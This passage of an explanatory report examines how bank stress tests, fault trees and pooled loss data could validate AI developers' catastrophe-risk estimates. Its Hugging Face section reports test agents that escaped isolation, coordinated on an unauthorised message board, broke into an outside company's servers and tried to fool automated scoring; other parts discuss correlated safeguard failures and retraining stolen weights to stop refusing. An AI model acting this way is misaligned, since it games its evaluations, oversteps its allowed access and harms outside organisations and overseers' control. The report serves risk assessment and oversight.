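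There is no agreed distribution over those conditions either. A bank can estimate how often interest rates and property prices have moved together, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that the main danger to AI agents comes from attackers who adapt, so past frequencies are of little use for predicting future ones. They call this Knightian uncertainty, which means that nobody knows the probabilities. As the Cauchy example showed, a different distribution can change which route looks most plausible, so a developer without one cannot rank the routes confidently. Its reverse stress test therefore has to be mostly qualitative, identifying what would have to happen but not how likely that is.

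A validator can still run the numerical version on the risk model, because the developer's formula can serve as a loss function. The aim is to find the most plausible way for the true yearly chance to be 1 in 100, ten times what the developer claims. Specialists put the number of serious attempts at between 5 and 20 a year, and the chance that a completed attack passes the threshold at between 0.2 and 20 per cent. If these are 90 per cent ranges, each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the other two factors are correct, the most plausible combination is about 12 attempts a year and a 16.5 per cent chance of passing the threshold. Under these assumptions, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100 or worse.

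The validator can use the result to see where the claim is most likely to fail. But the search covered only two of the four factors in the developer's formula, and nothing outside the formula.

### A reverse stress test of the developer's claim

In the qualitative version, the developer assumes that an attacker has used its AI model in an attack that caused more than $1 billion in damage. For each condition that must have held for the attack to happen, the developer asks what should have prevented it, what the developer could have monitored, and which finding would have justified withdrawing the model.

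| Condition | Safeguard | What to monitor | What would halt deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to use the AI model for mass harm | None that the developer controls | Serious attempts on its own service and on other developers' services | Nothing by itself, but a sharp rise would require a new estimate |
| The attempt gets past the safeguards | Refusals, a screening program and account checks | Success rate in continuous testing | A repeatable method that defeats all three |
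| The AI model gives help that makes a difference | Limits on its tools and knowledge | Trials with and without the AI model | Beginners completing a step that the estimate assumes only experts can manage |
| The attacker carries out the attack | Outside controls, such as checks on buyers of restricted goods | Changes to those controls | Loss of a control on which the estimate depends |
| The damage passes $1 billion before anyone contains it | Backups and emergency plans | Recovery times in drills | Recovery that takes much longer than the estimate assumes |

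The table has five conditions, but the developer's estimate has only four factors, and none of them separately measures the AI model's help. The estimate includes that help only implicitly, along with the attacker's skill and resources, in the 5 per cent chance that an attempt which gets past the safeguards is carried out. If the next version of the model is much more capable, that 5 per cent should rise, but nothing in the formula would prompt anyone to change it.

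Working backwards also gives the developer a numerical limit for its monitoring. If the other three factors are right, the claim of 1 in 1,000 holds only while no more than 10 per cent of attempts get past the safeguards (0.001 / (10 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.1). A test result of 20 per cent would double the estimate. The developer can decide how it would respond to such a result before launch, when it has less reason to explain the result away.

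The signals for the last two conditions have to come from drills and outside reports, because an attack would already be under way by the time the developer could observe either condition directly.

### Which safeguards fail together?

The developer can organise the conditions in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers have used since the 1960s to trace how complex equipment can fail. The disaster goes at the top and its possible causes go underneath. An "and" gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes below an "and" gate are independent, the developer multiplies their probabilities.

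Suppose the developer calculated its 10 per cent by multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards, because an attempt has to get past all of them. The AI model fails to refuse 50 per cent of serious attempts, the screening program misses 40 per cent and the account checks miss 50 per cent, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The next step in the reverse stress test is to look for anything that could make several safeguards fail at once. Suppose the screening program and the account checks both use the same AI model to read conversations, and any conversation the model misreads in the first safeguard is also misread in the second. The account checks then add no protection, and the chance of getting past the safeguards is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, which is the test result that would double the estimate. Nagaraj and Lee analyse a larger version of this problem, in which many companies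 run AI agents on one underlying model. A fault in that model affects all the agents at once, so adding more agents does not spread the risk.

Theft is worse, because thieves with a copy of the AI model could retrain it to stop refusing and would not face the other two safeguards. In a fault tree, theft therefore joins the three safeguards at an "or" gate, since theft alone defeats them all. If ten serious attempts a year used a stolen copy, the expected number of catastrophes would be 10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01 a year, ten times the developer's maximum. Halting deployment after a theft would not help, because the thieves would keep their copy, so the trigger has to be a failed security test.

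A fault tree suits equipment whose parts either work or fail. It handles time and feedback poorly, so it would be hard to represent an attacker who fails, learns from the attempt and returns a month later. It also contains only the causes its authors put into it.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their 2025 paper *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which applies methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace to AI. In their approach, analysts work both backwards from the catastrophe and forwards from features of the AI system, such as its capabilities, to harm in society. They can use each search to check the other. If the backward search shows that an attacker must persuade an employee to hand over a password, but the analysts never considered in the forward search whether the AI model is persuasive, they have found a capability they forgot to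 test. Likewise, if a capability leads to no branch of the fault tree, the tree may be missing a branch.

### Can a backward search find scenarios that nobody listed?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that reverse stress testing matters most when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They argue that this is the normal situation for AI agents, which act in the world instead of only answering questions.

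Controlling a condition that every route to a catastrophe shares can protect against routes that nobody has listed. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 30 tools. The agent could use three different tools in 24,360 possible orders, far too many for a person to examine. But if the company's fear is a huge unauthorised payment, and only two of the tools can send money, it can require a person's approval for large amounts on both. This blocks every sequence that would end in such a payment, including sequences that nobody has imagined.

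This works only if the condition is necessary. The agent might write a program that sends money without either tool, or persuade someone in accounts to make the payment. An analyst who had thought of neither would draw a fault tree with two branches and wrongly consider it complete. Working backwards spares people from imagining every possible sequence of actions, but they still have to imagine every possible last step.

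The first row of the developer's own table has the same weakness, since it assumes that a person intends to cause harm. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) describes the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as rogue behaviour by a swarm of AI agents. A fault tree that began with a malicious person would have had no branch for this attack, though adding one is easy now that the attack has happened.

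Failing to find a route to the catastrophe is also weak evidence that none exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes miss them. It adds that their work is particularly difficult when several AI agents interact.

A developer can roughly estimate how many routes to the catastrophe a search has missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If its 10 routes are also half of all the routes that exist, the total is about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every route is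 equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and miss the strange ones, so the number missing is probably higher than four.

### What bank stress tests have achieved

The best evidence for stress tests comes from early 2009, when US regulators tested the largest banks during the crisis. According to Judge, the tests gave investors credible information about the banks' health and helped the financial system recover. Share prices moved when the regulators published the results, which suggests that investors learned something new.

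Judge also explains why the regulators could be strict. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise money from investors. Regulators are normally reluctant to publish bad news about a bank if they cannot contain the panic that might follow. An AI developer has a similar problem when a reverse stress test reveals a serious fault a week before a launch. Staff are more likely to report the fault if the developer has already agreed to accept the consequences of a delay.

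Other stress tests have failed badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that supported much of the US mortgage market, passed their regulator's tests before the crisis and then needed about $190 billion of public money. House prices fell further than in the regulator's worst scenario. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds, was not yet part of the Federal Reserve's yearly test. Including it might not have helped, because the main scenario at the time assumed interest rates would fall. A reverse stress test might have done better, since anyone who asked what could ruin a bank with many long-term bonds would soon have thought of rising rates.

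Establishing whether stress tests prevent crises is much harder. The United States has gone 17 years since the 2009 tests without a banking crisis on the scale of 2008. If the tests halved the yearly chance of a major banking crisis, from 1 in 25 to 1 in 50, the probability of such a record would be about 71 per cent, only 1.4 times the roughly 50 per cent expected if they did nothing. Banks also had to hold more capital over the same period, and there have been too few crises to separate the two effects.

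An AI developer would face the same difficulty, but it could show what it had changed because of its reverse stress tests. For example, it could show that it had moved the account checks to a different AI model after finding the shared weakness. The Basel Committee applied a similar standard in 2009, when it wanted stress test results to influence decisions by boards and senior managers. It thought managers' support was particularly valuable when the tests revealed weaknesses that would be costly to fix.

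### The Bank of England's 2027 test

Financial regulators are now adding advanced AI scenarios to their tests. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the growing abilities of frontier AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of operational resilience, which examines how financial firms cope with disruption and restore services such as payments. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88 per cent of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

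The 2027 exercise will test banks and other financial firms, not the companies that develop AI. It is an ordinary stress test, because it starts from a disruption and examines the response. A good result would mean that the financial system could recover from the chosen scenario, but not that an AI model was unlikely to cause such a disruption.

The test could still provide evidence for the last row of the developer's table. If the developer assumed that firms would restore payments within a day, and the test shows that they need three days, the 2 per cent estimate of the chance that a completed attack passes the SB 53 threshold is probably too low.

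## Can pooled incident reports do for AI what shared loss data do for banks?

An AI developer can use a reverse stress test to identify which warning signs to watch for, but a single developer may see too few of them to estimate how often they occur. Banks have the same problem with large losses, so they share their loss records.

### How a loss consortium works

The best-known exchange is ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, founded in 2002 with 12 banks. *ORX seeks to double membership* reported that its chairman soon said it needed 20 to 30. The analysis in ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* covers 79 banks and draws on a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of about €520,000 per event.

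The records are comparable only if every bank counts losses the same way. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) required members to report every event with a gross loss of at least €20,000 and to classify it by business line, type and country. Losses with the same underlying cause count as one event. If a wrong figure in a bank's system leads it to misprice 500 trades, the bank reports one event. For losses of €10 million or more, members also have to give the alleged causes. The current edition, ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), has finer categories for causes and types of event.

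Banks would share less if competitors could recognise their losses. Under the 2011 standards, members reported the country of each loss, but ORX passed on only the region. It added new members' old records in special rounds of at least four banks. When a bank left, its data stayed in the pool, which protected the bank's anonymity and kept past losses from disappearing.

Members submit data four times a year, and ORX checks the data before anyone can use them, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. The 2011 standards also called for an independent party to review each bank's data every year.

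Banks differ in size, so members need a way to scale one another's losses. ORX uses gross income as a rough measure of how much business a bank does. Suppose banks with a combined yearly income of €400 billion report 20 frauds above €10 million in a year. That is one fraud per €20 billion of income, so a bank with an income of €2 billion might expect one every ten years. The losses and income must cover the same activities. A bank that leaves out its American losses must also leave out its American income, or it will look safer than it is.

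Scaling the size of a loss is harder. A loss caused by a dishonest trader, for example, may depend more on trading limits and supervision than on the bank's income. If one bank lost €500 million this way, a bank with a tenth of its income might scale the loss down to €50 million, which could be far too low.

Even with these rules, the pool is not a random sample of bank losses. It leaves out losses below €20,000, so the average event looks larger than it would in a bank's complete records. Banks choose whether to join, and new members may at first report only the activities for which they have good data. Legal concerns can delay a report. A bank that collapses after a fraud may never report it, so the pool could lack the kind of loss that other members most need to know about.

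### Who records AI incidents?

Several organisations record AI incidents, but none of their systems combines the features that make ORX useful. The public databases rely mainly on news coverage, while the reports that developers must send to governments are largely confidential.

| System | Who reports | What it covers | What the public can see | Volume and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a case, usually with news articles, and editors review it | Harm or near harm involving AI | The cases and their sources | More than 1,300 incidents by 2026, with gaps wherever the press has not reported |
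| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Researchers, who use a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database | Type of risk, cause and severity | The classifications | Same gaps as the database, plus possible classification errors |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that searches the world's news | Actual harm, and events that could have led to harm | The incidents and linked articles | Depends on press coverage |
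| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery; the public can also report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | An anonymised yearly summary | First summary due from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Individual reports are not a public database | No record yet, because the duty starts in January 2027 |
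| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Serious incidents, including their causes and the chain of events | The Code does not require developers to publish the reports | No public record from which to calculate a rate |

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make AI incident records easier to compare. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Like the ORX standards, the framework provides shared definitions, but it does not oblige anyone to report.

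Banks keep news reports separate from the losses that ORX members submit. *ORX News* collects losses from public sources, with a warning that ORX has not confirmed the information with its members. The public AI databases are closer to this news service than to the loss exchange. They are useful for finding out what can happen, but a count of news stories is a poor measure of how often it happens.

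SB 53 collects reports from the developers themselves, but only on a narrow set of events. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds: unauthorised access to an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. A theft of weights that injured nobody would not meet the first definition, although the thieves could use the copy for an attack a month later. ORX's threshold of €20,000 is tens of thousands of times lower than the $1 billion at which SB 53 treats damage as catastrophic, so banks learn about many failures long before one causes ruinous losses.

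Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to exchange information among themselves about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies carry out the agreement or use the information.

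### Five clean records instead of one

Suppose the developer that claims a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe joins a pool with four others. Each has four model-years without a catastrophe, so the pool has 20. By the earlier formula for a record without events, the upper bound on the yearly chance, at 95 per cent confidence, falls from 52.7 to 13.9 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but the new bound is still 139 times the developer's figure. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would make the pooled record only about 1.2 times as likely as a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would. The pool would need 749 developers with four model-years each to support the claim from clean records alone.

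The 13.9 per cent bound also holds only if the 20 model-years are independent. If shared training methods and safeguards reduce the evidence to the equivalent of eight independent model-years, the bound rises to 31.2 per cent.

It doesn't take a strong link to lose that much evidence. Statisticians use this formula for the average of n observations when every pair has the same correlation, ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

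With 20 model-years and a correlation of 0.08, the effective number is about eight. The formula is only a rough guide for events this rare, but it suggests that, at the same correlation, the effective number would never exceed 12.5 and the bound would never fall below about 21 per cent, however many developers were recruited.

A pooled figure may also understate the risk from the pool's worst member. Suppose four of the developers each have a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the fifth has a 1 in 125 chance because its safeguards are poor. The average is 1 in 500. The fifth developer could quote that average, although its own risk is four times as high. Banks reduce this problem by comparing themselves with similar banks, but a pool of five is too small to divide into groups.

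As a measure of exposure, model-years also don't account for how many people use an AI model or what it can access. A model with 100 million users and access to their email counts as one model-year for each year of deployment, the same as a model with 10,000 users and no tools. For some risks, the hours that AI agents work or the number of attempts to misuse the model would be a better equivalent of a bank's gross income.

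The pool would be far more informative if it included a catastrophe. If every developer's yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 independent model-years. A single case would therefore be strong evidence against that estimate, and the other four developers could learn from it without having a catastrophe themselves.

### Estimating the early steps

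AI developers can learn from a pool without waiting for a catastrophe if they also share precursors, which are less severe events that follow part of the same causal path. A precursor to a bank's ruin might be an unauthorised trade that the bank discovers the same evening. Insurers already share such near misses, along with losses, through their exchange, ORIC International, as its chief executive explains in Coombe's *It's all about data*.

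The nuclear industry learned the value of near misses after failing to use one that could have served as a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation interfered with the emergency cooling, but there were no serious consequences. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake after a similar valve failure, and part of the reactor core melted.

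Engineers organise such evidence in an event tree, which starts from an initial problem and branches at each point where a safeguard works or fails. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues explain that a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to use both methods on a large scale to estimate the chance of a reactor catastrophe. Like the developer's estimate, the study split the catastrophe into smaller, observable steps and combined their probabilities.

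Suppose the five developers pool records of serious attempts to use their AI models for mass harm, and the results match the developer's assumptions exactly:

| Step | Pooled record | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 200 in 20 model-years | 10 per model-year | 9 to 11 |
| Attempt gets past the safeguards | 20 of 200 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| Attacker then carries out the attack | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.3% to 22% |
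| Attack passes the SB 53 threshold | 0 of 1 | No useful estimate | Anything up to 95% |

The range widens at each step because fewer cases reach it. The pool provides good evidence about the first two steps, weak evidence about the third and almost none about the fourth. Multiplying the first three best estimates gives one completed attack per 20 model-years. The developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 also depends on its assumption that only one completed attack in 50 passes the threshold, and that assumption has to come from scenarios and expert judgement.

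Precursors can still show that a claimed probability is too low. If the first three factors were right, five or more completed attacks in 20 model-years would appear in only about 1 in 270 such records, assuming that attacks are independent. If the pool contained five, the rate would be one completed attack per four model-years, and the developer's estimate would rise to 1 in 200 even if the developer kept the optimistic 2 per cent for the last step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend updating estimates this way, using incidents alongside test results.

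Pooled reports include only the incidents that members notice. Suppose the pool records 200 attempts to get past safeguards, of which 20 succeed, a rate of 10 per cent. If monitoring missed half of the successful attempts because the AI model's answers looked harmless, the true count would be 40 successes in 220 attempts, or about 18 per cent. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer successful attempts than a careful one and might look safer.

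### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented precursor so far began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

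OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this unauthorised message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

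*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. It establishes that several early steps in a risk model are possible, because it shows that agents can escape the limits of a test, cooperate on a large scale and break into another company without anyone telling them to. A developer whose event tree treats each agent as acting alone would now have to change it.

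Turning the incident into a probability is much harder. The share of agents that joined the attack was 3.5 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000 and about 1.2 per cent if it launched 60,000. Neither figure is the chance that an isolated agent would attack a company, because these agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues have therefore supplied useful evidence about what agents do after they find such a group, but the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on the agents having found one.

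Under ORX's rule for losses with a common cause, all 700 agents would count as a single event. That seems right for estimating how often break-ins occur, since one faulty test set off the whole sequence. But to calculate a rate, a validator would also need to know how many comparable tests developers had run without a break-in. The rate would be very different if that number were 100 rather than 10,000, and there is no pooled count.

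The incident also shows a gap in the developer's unit of exposure, the model-year. It counts AI models in deployment, but this attack happened during internal testing, and the main AI model involved was internal. A developer could omit the break-in from its record and still truthfully say that its deployed AI models had caused no such event. To avoid this, it would have to count incidents and exposure from internal use as well.

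The incident provides the least evidence about the last step. It did not cause a catastrophe, and one case cannot establish how often a similar break-in would pass the SB 53 threshold. The agents broke in to get a better test score, whereas agents or people trying to do as much damage as possible might choose different targets and behave differently after getting in.

Suppose a risk model had put the chance of such a break-in at 1 in 10,000 per model-year. Even with 100 model-years of exposure, the chance of at least one would have been only about 1 per cent, so the estimate now looks far too low. That comparison is fair only if the risk model had defined this type of event in advance, because an analyst who first sees a strange event and then asks how unlikely it was can always find something surprising.

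### Why the records are incomplete

California's reporting system did not capture the break-in. According to the news site Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

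The investigation had limits that matter for validation. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it focused on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which is one of the quantities a risk model most needs. Congressman Casar later complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

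Even a carefully collected set of incidents can reflect what companies disclose more than the underlying risk. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports and three from OpenAI's. Anthropic may have more cases because it publishes more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its evaluations and acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones.

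News-based databases have a similar problem over time. If reports of AI-assisted fraud double in a year when the use of AI triples, reports per use have fallen by a third, but a reader who sees only the number of reports would think the risk had doubled. More press interest could also raise the number of reports without any change in fraud.

Investigators often cannot tell whether an incident involved AI. Suppose they study 1,000 cyberattacks and find clear evidence of AI in 100, clear evidence against it in 400 and too little evidence in the other 500. The share of attacks that involved AI could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent. Even when AI was involved, an attack belongs in a developer's risk estimate only if that developer's model contributed to it. For example, a criminal who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note would probably have sent the note anyway.

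Developers have reasons to keep incidents to themselves, since a report can lead to lawsuits, embarrass the company before a launch or teach attackers a new method. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation. The investigation may be justified, but a company that expects one after every near miss has an incentive to look less carefully for them.

Anonymity helps persuade banks to share loss data, but it is much harder to provide in an industry with so few AI developers. In a pool of five developers, each member knows its own incidents, so any other incident must have come from one of four companies, and a single detail about the product could identify which one.

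### Protected reports and shared warnings

Aviation offers one way to protect people who report incidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before publishing a report. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

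An AI version of NASA's aviation safety reporting system could let engineers report a failed safeguard to a neutral body without going through their employer's lawyers. It would probably collect more reports of near misses, possibly in enough detail to reveal common causes. But the reports alone would not produce reliable incident rates. NASA warns that the number of reports in its database does not show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

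Serious incidents need more than voluntary reports. When an aircraft crashes, US investigators can demand evidence, and courts cannot use their official report to decide claims for damages. This lets investigators look for causes without deciding who should pay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a less demanding proposal, under which AI companies would log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

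Another proposal is an information-sharing centre for AI, which the White House included in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Banks have had one for cyberattacks since 1999. If one developer discovers a trick that defeats its safeguards, a centre could warn the others the same day. These warnings would reduce the risk, but they would do little to validate an estimate of it unless the centre also recorded how many attempts had failed.

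OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November 2026 the state published proposals to expand incident reporting, among other measures. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) linked the proposals to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A lower reporting threshold would capture more precursors, including cases like the Hugging Face break-in, but the state could not calculate rates from them without exposure counts.

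The state could collect those counts through a reporting system that already exists. Large developers have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could ask them to add the number of AI models in use, the hours their agents worked, the number of serious attempts they detected and how many got past each safeguard. It could then publish only the totals for all developers, which would be enough to fill the first two rows of the pooled table. Readers who saw a total of 20 successful attempts out of 200 could not tell from it which companies had the failures or how the attackers succeeded.

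## Can anyone validate the probability of something without precedent?

Pooled incident reports can support the early steps of the developer's estimate, but they don't include the catastrophe itself. A validator's options for dealing with that gap depend on how much people know about the catastrophe.

| Kind of event | Banking example | AI example | What a validator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has happened elsewhere | A trader at another bank hides huge losses | A criminal uses an AI model in a ransomware attack | The estimate, against pooled records |
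| It has never happened, but people know the steps | Before 2007, a fall in house prices across the whole United States | An attack using an AI model passes the SB 53 threshold | Each step, and the links between steps |
| Nobody has described it | No example is possible | No example is possible | Only the allowance that the estimate makes for it |

Most rare bank losses belong in the top row. Pooled loss data and most backtesting work only for that row, because they require an event that has already happened to somebody. Expert scenarios and reverse stress tests can also be used for the middle row. No banking tool gives a probability for events in the bottom row, although exercises such as dark speculation can move some of them out of it.

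### Do small harms predict large ones?

Banks have another way to estimate losses larger than any in their records. They fit a curve to the smaller losses and extend it. In many fields the curve is a power law:

chance that a loss is at least S = C / S^μ

C is a constant, and the exponent μ determines how quickly large losses become rare. If μ is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare.

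Suppose AI causes 100 incidents a year that cost at least $1 million each, and the exponent is 1. Incidents costing at least $1 billion should then be 1,000 times rarer, or one every ten years. But an exponent estimated from only 100 incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, which would mean one such incident every two and a half to 40 years.

That calculation also assumes that large and small harms lie on the same curve. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) describes a process that would produce such a curve. An accident starts small, and at each stage it has the same chance of escalating and multiplying the damage. If one accident in five escalates, and each escalation makes the damage ten times larger, losses ten times as large are one-fifth as common. That gives an exponent of about 0.7, which is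 what the paper finds in 99 nuclear incidents and accidents.

For AI, the same kind of process would have to produce both the $1 million and the $1 billion incidents, with no barrier that stops the larger ones and nothing that makes them unusually likely. This is believable for some cyberattacks, since an intruder who gets into a small company's network might also get into a cloud provider's. It's much less believable for biological weapons. A thousand frauds committed with chatbots contain almost no information about how often someone will try to start an epidemic, because frauds don't escalate into epidemics.

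The curve also has to stay the same over time. Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear incidents became about 70 per cent less frequent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, with no significant change in the proportion that were very costly. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), which used a much larger dataset, concluded that the distribution of damage did change, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. If researchers can disagree about this after six decades of nuclear records, a curve fitted to a few years of AI incidents deserves little trust for losses of $1 billion.

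### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Without a usable curve, the developer has to rely on its argument that four factors multiply to 1 in 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

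P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

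Now suppose a validator gives the AI developer's argument a 10 per cent chance of failing, and thinks the yearly risk would be 5 per cent if it did:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059

The claim of 1 in 1,000 becomes 5.9 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. If better safeguards cut the developer's own figure to 1 in 10,000 and the validator's two inputs stayed the same, the total would fall only to 5.1 in 1,000.

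The result depends heavily on those inputs. This table gives the total per 1,000 model-years:

| Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails: 0.1% | Risk if it fails: 1% | Risk if it fails: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Retractions and published errors give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers stay in print. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, but most were slips in rounding or copying. The validator needs to know how often arguments contain errors large enough to change their conclusions.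 Outside reviewers could measure this for AI by checking, say, 40 published risk models and counting those whose results changed materially once errors were corrected. They would still miss any error that the whole field shares.

It also helps to split the argument into theory, model and calculation, as Ord and colleagues do. The developer's theory might be that catastrophes come from people who misuse its AI model. Its risk model is the product of four factors, and its calculation is multiplying them. If the validator gives the theory a 97 per cent chance of being adequate, the risk model 94 per cent given that theory, and the calculation 99 per cent, the whole argument has about a 90 per cent chance of being sound. The validator can spend little time on the arithmetic because it is the part least likely to be wrong.

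The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. A validator might fall back on the expert survey, whose highest figure is about 1 in 200 per model-year if ten frontier models share the risk equally. That would put the total at 1.4 in 1,000. The pool's 20 clean model-years can't exclude the 5 per cent figure, because a risk that high would still produce a clean record 36 per cent of the time.

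For this reason, 5.9 in 1,000 should not replace the developer's estimate. The formula is more useful for working backwards from an acceptable total risk. If a regulator will accept a total of 2 in 1,000, and the argument has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the developer has to show that the yearly risk would be no more than 1.1 per cent even if its main argument were wrong. Ord and colleagues applied this test to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

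One objection is that a flawed argument might have overestimated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when a report claims an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher. That is convincing at one in a billion, but less so at 1 in 1,000, since the developer's own best guess was lower, at 1 in 16,000. Ord and colleagues also describe a case in which a correction lowered the estimate. The safety analysis for an earlier accelerator put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. Five years after the machine started running, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning, and their corrected limit was below one in a trillion.

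The risk if a safety argument fails can be small. This answers another objection, that the formula would rule out everything because any safety argument might be wrong. A spelling checker would have no plausible way to kill 50 people even if its safety argument were faulty, but several ways have already been described for an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws.

Ord and colleagues mainly recommend adding a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, both fail only 1 per cent of the time, and the total drops from 5.9 to 1.5 in 1,000. If the second argument fails in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same safeguard tests, the total is about 3.5 in 1,000. The developer might pair its four-factor estimate with evidence that its AI model adds nothing to what attackers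 can already do with other tools. That argument would still hold if the estimate of how many people attempt mass harm were wrong.

### Why a list of scenarios gives a lower bound

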